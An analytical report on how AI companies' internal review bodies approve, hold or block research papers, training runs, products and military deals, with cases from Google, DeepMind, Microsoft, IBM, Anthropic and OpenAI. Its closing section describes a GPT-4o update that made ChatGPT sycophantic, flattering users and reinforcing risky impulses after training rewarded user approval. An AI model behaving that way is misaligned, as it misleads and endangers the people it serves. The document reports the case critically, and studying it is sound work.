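The committee endorsed open-source code, two papers in *Nature*, and a public database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. The database grew to more than 200 million structures. As of September 2022, DeepMind knew of no misuse.

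This review seems to have served the public well, but it was an easy test of the committee's independence. The specialists favoured a wide release, which was also excellent publicity for DeepMind. Academic scientists were about to publish a rival system, RoseTTAFold, so secrecy would have gained the company little. Five DeepMind employees wrote the account, and they don't describe the committee overruling the project team.

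AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins interact with DNA and other molecules, was a harder case. In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) explain that a responsibility team assessed the risks and benefits with the project team and outside experts. The RSC then reviewed the assessment and gave "further feedback on the release", which the paper doesn't describe. By then DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts over the course of the AlphaFold project. After comparing the new model with other prediction tools and with public databases that already contained virus structures, it concluded that releasing the model would not materially increase the risk.

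DeepMind nevertheless withheld AlphaFold 3's code at first and let scientists use most of the model's abilities through a free website, where it planned a limited trial of screening for dangerous requests. Many scientists objected, and in November 2024 the company released the code for non-commercial use. If reviewers had already concluded that the model was safe to release, biosecurity is unlikely to explain the ban on commercial use. A more likely reason is that Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company with the same parent, had helped develop the model and wanted to make money from it. Because the safety review and the commercial decision produced a single set of restrictions, it is easy to credit the reviewers with limits that protected the business.

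### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Companies may review employees' papers before publication to avoid revealing trade secrets or exposing customers' data, for example. In 2020 Google also began requiring researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up certain subjects, Reuters reported that December, based on internal documents and interviews with researchers. The subjects included face analysis and the classification of people by race, gender or politics, where a review could plausibly protect the public. But they also included the oil industry, China, Israel, self-driving cars and recommendation systems, many of which are sensitive mainly for Google's business or its relations with governments.

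In one example, a senior manager told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems, the technology YouTube uses to choose what people see next. According to Reuters, a draft had warned that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation, while the published version said they could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity. The edit left readers less informed about these systems.

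The best-known dispute over Google's publication reviews began in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, wrote a paper with Mitchell, other Google employees and academics including the linguist Emily Bender. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that ever larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from their training data, and produce fluent text that readers mistake for understanding. Google was already using language models in its search engine. In November, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its Google authors' names.

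Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave the company's version in an email to staff. He wrote that Gebru and the others had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, although such reviews required two weeks, and that someone had approved and submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' feedback. A team from several departments then decided the paper did not meet Google's standard for publication because they thought it ignored research on making models more efficient and on reducing bias. Gebru had set conditions for staying at the company, including the names of everyone Google had consulted and their exact feedback. Dean said that Google could not meet those conditions and accepted her resignation.

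Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. She also objected that managers first conveyed the criticism through a confidential document she was not allowed to see. Other employees disputed Dean's description of the procedure. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review.

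Google's explanation is hard to accept in full. The paper may well have missed relevant work, and a two-week rule is reasonable if the company applies it to everyone. But researchers usually fix missing references by adding them, and taking Google's name off the paper would not improve its scholarship. The conference's own expert reviewers also accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021. The demand makes more sense as Google's attempt to protect itself by keeping its name off a critique of a technology it was selling. IRB rules give researchers a right to written reasons and a chance to respond, and a similar right at Google might have kept this disagreement from ending in a departure.

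Google promised to improve its research review process. Reuters reported in February 2021 that the company was testing a questionnaire to assess the risk of research projects and help scientists through the reviews, and that Google expected most papers to need no extra checks.

### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind

By 2025 the main concern had shifted from embarrassment to competition. That April the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish papers. "Strategic" papers about generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and researchers had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth releasing. One former researcher said they could not imagine the company now publishing the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models. DeepMind replied that its updated policies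 preserved its teams' ability to publish.

Delaying publication can benefit the public. If a paper explained how to make models much better at designing toxins, many people would want reviewers to hold it back, and rivals with weaker safeguards can copy a new training method within weeks. But the reported rules selected papers by their strategic value rather than their danger. The newspaper's sources also said DeepMind had blocked research that showed its Gemini model in a poor light against competitors, which customers would have benefited from reading.

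In another reported case, DeepMind stopped a paper on security weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it feared the paper would look like an attack on a rival. A person close to the company denied that it blocks security papers and said it follows a responsible disclosure policy, which normally means giving the affected company time to fix a fault before the details are published. A short hold to allow a fix protects users, but a permanent one to avoid conflict between two companies does not.

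### Who approves a training run or a model for internal use?

A model can be dangerous even if nobody outside the company uses it. Thieves may steal it, employees may connect it to sensitive systems, and researchers may use it to build a more powerful successor that they understand less well. A release review comes too late to address these risks, or never takes place because the company doesn't release the model.

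Anthropic disclosed a model of this kind, "Model 2", in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that employees were using it heavily for coding and other work, but that the company had no plan to release it and described it as one of many exploratory versions. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for the company's Mythos 5. Mowshowitz discusses these scores in *Anthropic Risk Report* and suspects that Model 2 may be specialised for internal tasks, or that Anthropic may consider it too capable to release.

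Anthropic reviews models before its staff start using them, and its August Risk Report has a section on this "pre-internal-deployment review process". The evaluator METR later examined the chapter containing that section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". The review appeared in October, months after employees had begun using Model 2, so it could not have delayed the decision to let them use it.

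Companies' published policies are clearer about stopping a dangerous project than about who approves one. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, several companies promise to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready. That promise takes effect when a test finds such a capability, after the training run has started. Google does require approval for some high-risk internal uses, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer presumably has to approve large training runs.

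In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's policy, as rewritten in February, had "no pre-deployment gate mechanism" and that the company had dropped its procedure for pausing. The first objection is slightly overstated, given the officer's role. But Anthropic's pauses since then have indeed looked more like management decisions than the results of a fixed procedure.

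After incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic put a project-level hold on work that customers would never see. It paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The company explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it stopped the higher-risk tasks for several weeks while it built an automated monitor for them. Most then resumed, but some remained on hold until someone could review them by hand.

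The larger delay was to pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a very large amount of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

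Amodei wrote "We recently decided", and his paragraph on the training delay does not credit the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or any other review body with asking for it. The news report by Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, does not either. The officer may have recommended the delay, or at least approved it. But if the chief executive made the choice himself, the delay is evidence that he was cautious, not that reviewers have the power to hold a training run, and a more impatient chief executive could have started the run in November.

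Outsiders also can't easily tell how much work stopped. In the LessWrong comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person wondered if Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) assumed the pause was real but still estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research would continue. So short a delay does little to slow AI down, but that matters less if the aim is to improve security before the model exists.

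Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Researchers can presumably use it for safety work immediately. Anthropic will have to decide which models qualify and which research counts as capabilities research. The second decision may be difficult when an improvement to the company's software helps both kinds of work.

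Lifland expects this wait to have a larger effect than the pretraining delay. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, regards 14 days as hopelessly short and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

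A two-week wait would give reviewers time to test a model before researchers relied on it, but as Amodei words it, the wait ends after a fixed number of days whether or not reviewers are satisfied. Amodei wants the law to go further and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days and a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. His proposal would also let the government block a training run, a power that no review body at Anthropic is publicly known to have used.

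## Which projects have reviewers stopped or changed?

Reviewers at Google, Microsoft and IBM have refused or restricted a handful of products and customer deals. Besides Microsoft's refusal to supply facial recognition to a California police department, six cases are public in enough detail to compare. The companies voluntarily disclosed five of them, and the most recent became public through a leak.

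| Proposal | Review body | Outcome | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring for a financial firm (Google, 2020) | Lemonaid, a Google Cloud committee | Block, then a hold on similar deals | Interviews with company officials |
| Face recognition to spot fevers and masks (IBM, 2020) | AI Ethics Board | Block | Interviews with company officials |
| General-purpose facial recognition (Google, 2018) | AI Principles reviewers, level not stated | Hold | Company announcement |
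| New emotion-reading services (Google, 2020) | Advanced Technology Review Council | Hold | Interviews with company officials |
| Imitation of voices (Microsoft, 2021) | Sensitive Uses panel | Conditions | Interviews with company officials |
| Voice control for drone swarms (Google, 2026) | Unnamed ethics review | Withdrawal | Leaked records |

### Two customers who heard no

In September 2020 Google's cloud division considered helping a financial company use AI to decide whom to lend money to. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. The proposal went to a committee known internally as Lemonaid, made up of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers who review possible deals. In October they voted unanimously against it, according to Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), which is based on interviews with the heads of AI ethics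 at Google, Microsoft and IBM. Because the system would have learned from past lending, the committee thought it could repeat old discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups.

Lemonaid then told the sales team to skip every deal that involved creditworthiness until research on unfair bias had advanced enough. This probably had a larger effect than the vote, which blocked only one deal. Google still hoped to sell credit tools someday, and it does not appear to have announced whether it has lifted the policy. Of the older cases, this one is the best evidence that reviewers can stop something valuable, because it involved a real customer and a lot of money.

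Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt its facial recognition software to spot fevers and face coverings. IBM's AI Ethics Board, which the company set up in 2018 to review new services, declined. It concluded that people could do these checks by hand with less intrusion on privacy, because no photographs would end up in an AI database. In 2021 the board had about 20 members, all department leaders, and Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy officer, was a co-chair.

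The board was right to compare the system with a person at the door as well as ask how accurate the software was. Its decision was barely tested, though, because IBM stopped offering facial recognition altogether within months. The board also discusses technologies before anyone proposes a project. In 2021 it was considering implants and wearable devices that connect computers to the brain, which could help disabled people control their movements but might let hackers manipulate someone's thoughts.

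### Holds on faces and emotions

Google announced its first known hold in December 2018, six months after it published the AI Principles. It would not yet offer a general-purpose facial recognition API, which other companies could have built into their software to identify people. 9to5Google reported that Google wanted to work through "important technology and policy questions" first and had paused a "small number" of other uses, which it did not name, for similar reasons. Reviewers had also changed some projects to state the model's limits clearly and reduce opportunities for misuse.

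Amazon and Microsoft were already selling facial recognition, so Google probably lost some business because of the hold. In 2019 Google released a narrower service that let approved media companies recognise only celebrities, but it does not appear to have released the general version. A hold with no deadline or stated conditions for ending it can have much the same effect as a block.

The second hold came in 2020, when Google's Advanced Technology Review Council held back new services that infer feelings from faces. The council, then made up of more than a dozen senior executives and engineers, acted partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. Because of that decision, another Google Cloud committee, Iced Tea, began reviewing a service in 2021 that Google had sold since 2015, which sorted photographs of people into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise.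 The council's reasoning, if sound, applied equally to this older service, but withdrawing a product that customers already use is harder than declining to build a new one. Reuters did not report how the review ended.

### A voice that Microsoft would sell with conditions

Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice can reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. It could restore speech to people who have lost it, or make a politician appear to say things they never said. The Sensitive Uses panel debated the product for more than two years and consulted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, before approving its full release in February 2021.

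The approval requires Microsoft to verify that the person whose voice it copies has consented, and a team that includes Responsible AI Champs has to approve each purchase. These conditions are better than a warning in the documentation because they apply before a customer gets the product. But Reuters published its article only seven months after the release, which was too soon to tell how strictly Microsoft would enforce them. The only account of the debate comes from Natasha Crampton, who was in charge of responsible AI at the company.

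All four cases Reuters reported in 2021 have the same problem, because the companies chose which refusals to talk about. They did so while officials in Europe and the United States were drafting rules for AI, and they told Reuters they would welcome clear regulation if it was flexible. Examples of self-restraint help them make that argument. The accounts may be entirely accurate, but they can't be treated as a fair sample of what the committees decided.

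### The drone swarm contest

In early 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. The software would turn a commander's spoken order, such as "left", into digital instructions for the swarm. US Special Operations Command's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group ran the contest with the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. The contest was to last six months, and its later stages involved "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", so competitors could see that it was heading towards weapons.

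Google's proposal advanced in a Pentagon drone swarm contest, but on 11 February 2026, a few weeks after submitting it, the company told the government that it was dropping out. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) revealed the withdrawal on 28 April. Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review and that Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing".

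According to the fuller text of the story in UAS Vision, *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, several employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed. A spokesperson for Google Public Sector, which sells to governments, told Bloomberg that "after reviewing this project, we decided not to pursue a bid". The company wanted to concentrate on work where its models are most effective, and the spokesperson did not address questions about an ethics review. Deciding "not to pursue a bid" is an odd way to describe leaving a contest that Google had already entered and done well in, but the statement confirms that the company reviewed the project in some way.

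The ethics review probably caused the withdrawal, since Google left abruptly after its entry had succeeded and could have foreseen a staff shortage just as easily a few weeks earlier. But the public evidence shows only that the withdrawal followed the review. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* describes the project as one that the review "could not approve", which Bloomberg did not report. The reviewers may have blocked the bid or given advice that an executive accepted. Google may also have been short of engineers. No one has publicly identified the review body.

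Google submitted a proposal before the review that apparently ended its participation, which suggests a weakness in the process even if the result was sound. Either nobody had reviewed the project at the start, or an earlier reviewer had let it through and someone later disagreed. Either way, Google could have saved its staff work and avoided surprising the Pentagon by deciding sooner.

If reviewers did stop the bid, they did so a year after Google removed the ban on weapons from its AI Principles, so they presumably relied on the looser test of benefits against risks or on an unpublished rule. The news pleasantly surprised Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind over its military work. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) concludes that Google has an ethics review "with teeth that bite, at least sometimes". Turner had no reason to flatter the company, but inferred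 this from the news and does not claim to have seen the review.

Anthropic reached a different decision about the same contest. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic submitted an entry while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Anthropic judged that the entry did not cross the limits its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon did not select the entry. The two companies may have proposed different things, so the difference does not show that either judgement was wrong. But a general position on autonomous weapons settles little about a project in which a human commander gives orders to drones that otherwise fly themselves.

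### Gemini on classified networks

On 27 April, the day before the drone story appeared, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, which the armed forces use for work such as planning missions and choosing targets. Most of what is known about the terms comes from a person who described them to The Information, a technology news site. According to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), the Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

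The agreement also says that Google's models are not intended for, and "should not be used for", autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without "appropriate human oversight and control". But it gives Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions. According to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. He also thought the contract appeared to require Google to remove technical safeguards that interfered with a lawful use.

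Google called the arrangement a responsible way to support national security, since it gives the Pentagon access to commercial models on ordinary industry terms. The Pentagon has said it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Several of Google's competitors had accepted similar terms, but Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

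Very little is known about whether anyone reviewed this deal before Google signed it. In January 2026 Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's vice-president for global affairs, told employees that the company had a "robust process" for judging defence partnerships against the AI Principles. His test, as Claw Times quotes it from a Business Insider report, was "whether the benefits substantially exceed the risks". In October Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against the Principles and its acceptable-use policies, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). These statements describe Google's general practice. The company does not appear to have said which body reviewed the Gemini agreement, when, or what it recommended.

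Google told Bloomberg that it had amended an existing contract, which makes the question harder to answer (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). An amendment may look more routine than a new bid and so be less likely to prompt a review, even when it moves a model onto networks where its maker can't see what it is doing. Google has not explained whether an amendment needs its own review.

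Turner's essay contains the most detailed inside account of the months before the signing. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a new review body. The body's seven members would advise on contracts and could delay them by up to ten days. If executives overruled the body, they would have to disclose this to all AI employees in a yearly report. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They referred Turner to their own staff, who liked it but said an answer would take months, and Google signed before Turner received one.

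Google could have reviewed the deal without Turner hearing of it, so that episode does not prove that the company skipped its own review. Few people at Google seem to have heard about the deal. Transformer reported that senior managers had assured staff that Google would not give in to the Pentagon's demands, and that employees learned of the agreement from news stories. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that an internal memo on responsible AI and military partnerships did not acknowledge the agreement. More than 600 employees had signed a letter against classified work. Quartz (2026) reported that they also wanted a standing ethics board that included employees to evaluate military deals, so they evidently considered the existing process inadequate.

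The agreement was still in place in October, when two DeepMind researchers resigned. One, Andreas Kirsch, told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified use. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the other, Sofia Liguori, had used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after the deal became public.

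The two decisions may not reflect a consistent policy of selling general tools but not building weapons. In 2018, Google held back a facial recognition service, and it treated the fact that customers could have used it for almost anything as a reason for caution. A drone contest is easier to review than the Gemini agreement because reviewers know what the software is for. For the agreement, they would have had to weigh the benefits and risks of every lawful military use, which Turner argues is impossible if Google can't know what the uses will be. Reviewers could still have examined the terms and asked for binding limits, or for some record of use that an auditor with a security clearance could inspect.

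The distinction may not keep Google out of the work it declined, since the Pentagon could perhaps use Gemini for part of the job that Google's engineers stopped doing in February. A general-purpose language model can turn a commander's spoken words into instructions, and a swarm that obeys a commander might well count as having "appropriate human oversight".

### Why nobody can calculate a refusal rate

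The companies publish some counts of reviews but hardly ever publish the outcomes, so it is hard to tell what share of projects reviewers turn down. The refusals that become public are few and unrepresentative.

Suppose that a company carries out 500 reviews in a year, about as many as Google reported for 2023, and that outsiders know of five refusals. Dividing one by the other gives 1%. But the number of known refusals depends on two things, the true refusal rate and the chance that a refusal becomes public:

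known refusals = reviews × true refusal rate × share of refusals that become public

With 500 reviews and five known refusals, the last two terms must multiply to 1%. Many pairs of numbers do that.

| Share of refusals that become public | Actual refusals | True refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 1% |
| 50% | 10 | 2% |
| 20% | 25 | 5% |
| 5% | 100 | 20% |
| 2% | 250 | 50% |

A company that approves nearly every project could look the same from outside as one that rejects half. Nobody knows which row best describes any real company. The share of refusals that become public is unlikely to be 100%, since Google's lending refusal stayed private for almost a year and might never have come out if Reuters had not asked.

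The true rate could also be lower than 1%. The public cases at Google run from 2018 to 2026, and dividing several years of refusals by one year of reviews would overstate the rate. If the five refusals in the example came from eight years with 500 reviews each, the known rate would be one in 800.

The refusal rate also leaves out weak proposals that teams drop before review. Suppose reviewers refused only the five projects, but another 120 teams dropped their ideas because they expected a refusal. Reviewers then stopped 125 of 620 ideas, or 20%, although their recorded refusal rate is 1%. Lemonaid's policy on credit scoring would have had this effect. Once the sales team knew to skip such deals, Google could turn away dozens of customers without the committee recording another refusal. Refusals may therefore fall because people have learned what a strict review body will not accept, or because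 a lax one has given up objecting.

Redesigns also make refusals harder to count. Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice would be counted as an approval, but the panel approved selling it only with checks on consent. If 60 of the 495 approved projects in the example went ahead only after reviewers had removed the part they objected to, then reviewers stopped something in 65 of the 500 cases, or 13%. Adding the 120 abandoned ideas gives 185 of 620, or 30%. The result depends on how large a change must be to count as a refusal, and people could easily disagree about that in good faith.

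Even a company that opened its files might be unable to produce a reliable count of ethical refusals. Google Public Sector evaluates hundreds of government opportunities a year and turns many down for ordinary commercial reasons. The drone contest was officially recorded as a problem of "resourcing", so a count based on stated reasons would have missed it.

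## What happens when a review conflicts with a launch date or a deal?

The Google committee that reviewed a lending project turned down the client while the sale was still a possibility. Reviewers' job is harder when a competitor has already launched or the company has promised a product for a certain week, because executives can then see what the company would lose by waiting. Most accounts of such disputes come from employees, former directors and leaked documents, and the companies contest parts of them.

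### The Bard review

In March 2023 two Google reviewers tried to stop the release of Bard, the company's answer to ChatGPT. They thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's reprint of an April 2023 New York Times article. The Times reported that Jen Gennai, who led the RESIN team, edited their risk assessment, removing the recommendation to wait and playing down the risks. Gennai replied that because Bard was an experiment, it wasn't the reviewers' role to advise on whether to launch it. She also said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms".

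Bloomberg published a similar account later that month, which Insurance Journal ran as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Its sources said Gennai had overruled the assessment. Gennai replied that the decision wasn't solely hers. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

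These accounts can be reconciled, because Gennai could have added risks to the list and still removed the reviewers' conclusion. The executives would then have learned more about what might go wrong, but not that Bard's reviewers wanted to wait. Neither newspaper published the document, so outsiders can't tell what the executives knew. Google's procedure allows an escalation to end in approval with conditions, as this one formally did, but escalation is of little use if senior people don't hear about the disagreement.

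Google had already begun to relax its standards. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), citing the Times, reported that after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessments of potential harm. Meanwhile, some Meta employees were circulating memos that urged faster approval of AI projects. Google gave its products readiness scores in several categories. In December, Gennai told the RESIN team that a product still needed 100% for child safety, but that for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". Bloomberg doesn't explain how Google calculated the scores, so it is unclear how much worse a product at 80% would be.

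Other employees had doubts about Bard. When Google asked staff to test it, one wrote that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another wrote that its scuba advice could kill someone. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Current and former workers told Bloomberg that managers had instructed ethics staff not to obstruct generative AI tools or try to get them cancelled.

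Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority, and some employees thought, perhaps correctly, that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Google first offered Bard to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain, and the public had already been using ChatGPT for months. The executives' decision to launch is therefore easier to defend than the removal of the recommendation, if the Times' sources described that removal correctly.

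Two employees also told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of Google's products were "almost entirely voluntary". The exceptions were research papers, Google Cloud's deals and products, and sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. That fits Google's 2022 statement that a team "can request" a review.

Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February 2023, although ethicists and other employees had warned ten months earlier that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. These warnings concerned the technology in general, and it is unclear whether a review body considered them as a reason to hold Bing's release.

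### The safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft shared

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful OpenAI models before release. Three disputes about the board have become public, partly through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk argued that the company had abandoned its charitable mission.

The earliest dispute was about what the joint board had approved. In December 2022 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's directors that the joint board had cleared three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later asked for the paperwork and learned that it had cleared only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article about Altman's brief dismissal in 2023. The two unapproved features let users adapt the model to particular tasks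 and use it as a personal assistant.

Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it. Altman didn't mention the test to the directors in hours of briefings, and one of them, Tasha McCauley, reportedly heard of it when an employee took her aside after a meeting. Microsoft first denied in June 2024 that the test had used GPT-4. It then confirmed to the New York Times that it had, and that the safety board had not approved the test.

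Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified about the test in May 2026. She did not think the model was very dangerous but wanted OpenAI "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Microsoft already had the model, so it could begin a test whether or not the joint board had met, and OpenAI's reviewers had no way to stop it.

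The best evidence comes from the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, because a senior executive described it under oath. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, Murati answered "No". *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, whose account did not match Altman's. Memos by Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, quote Kwon's written reply to Murati, which included the words "confused where sam got that impression".

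Murati then made sure the model went through the board. At the trial, however, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, testified on that assumption that directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. His opinion is reasonable, but Murati's testimony contradicts the assumption. The evidence indicates that a false statement was made about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review, and that Murati had it reviewed anyway.

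It doesn't establish that Altman lied, since he could have misunderstood a lawyer. An OpenAI representative has called the matter "not a big deal". Murati now runs a competing company, but she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Musk lost the case, according to Tabios's *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), but the verdict doesn't help much either, because the case was about OpenAI's change into a business, not who had described its review rules correctly.

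The model did get its review, which supports the OpenAI representative's position, but only because Murati distrusted what she had heard and checked it. If executives can pass on exemptions by word of mouth, one will eventually reach someone too busy or too junior to check it. Directors are in an even worse position because they rely on executives for much of their information. Toner described Altman's explanations as always "innocuous-sounding" and said that after years of them the four directors who dismissed him "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune (2024); OpenAI did not respond to the magazine).

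### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI reportedly made the safety tests for its major model GPT-4o fit the launch date, though nobody at the company seems to have argued for skipping them. OpenAI introduced the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, the Washington Post reported that employees had felt pressure to finish a new set of tests for catastrophic risks in about a week. One source told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

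OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. A member of its preparedness team told the Post that the tests had met the requirements but that the company was rethinking how it did them. In September the Wall Street Journal put the testing time at nine days and reported that a later analysis had found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's August system card rated the model "medium" for persuasion. The company's framework at the time allowed it to release models rated medium or lower, so a slower review that produced the same rating would have led to the same decision.

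A short review is weaker, even if the testers complete every item on the list. Suppose a dangerous fault appears in one conversation in 10,000. Testers who examine 2,000 conversations have about an 18% chance of seeing it, while testers who examine 20,000 have about an 86% chance. Computers can generate the conversations overnight, but people need time to study odd results and work out what else to try. Reviewers who have found nothing after a week can't easily ask executives for a hold, because they have only a suspicion to support the request.

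### When testers thought the model felt "slightly off"

OpenAI's testers suspected a problem when the company updated GPT-4o again in April 2025. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about how the review went wrong, but it is the company's own account.

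The problem began in reinforcement learning, where OpenAI uses several measures to decide which of the model's answers to reward. For this update it added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like being agreed with, and OpenAI believes that the new measure and other changes together weakened the main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy. Staff had earlier given other explanations. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, who blamed a system message, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation.

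The finished update then went through several checks, which had very different weight in the decision.

| Check | Result in April 2025 | Weight at the time | What OpenAI promised afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests, mostly for malicious use | Presumably passed | Could block a launch | No change announced |
| Tests for faults such as hallucination and deception | Not stated | Mostly tracked progress | Such faults can block a launch |
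| Tests of ability and personality on prepared questions | Generally good | Counted towards launching | Broader tests |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | Counted towards launching | Good results need not outweigh other concerns |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some thought it "felt" slightly off | Too subjective to block this launch | Can block a launch |
| Tests for sycophancy | None in the launch process | None | Added to the process |

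OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched because the trial users had responded well. But a trial that measures what users like can't show that a model is pleasing them too much, and will probably score such a model higher, so the good result was quite possibly caused by the fault itself. The decision would look reasonable if each check were an independent opinion, since several were in favour and one was vaguely against.

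None of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy during the hands-on tests either, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. Some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. Other employees were researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. A reviewer who wanted to stop the update would have had to connect the testers' unease with that research, and OpenAI doesn't describe anyone whose job was to do that.

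The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system message that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI deserves credit for acting quickly, which is easier when a company runs a model on its own servers. But a very large number of people had already used the faulty version.

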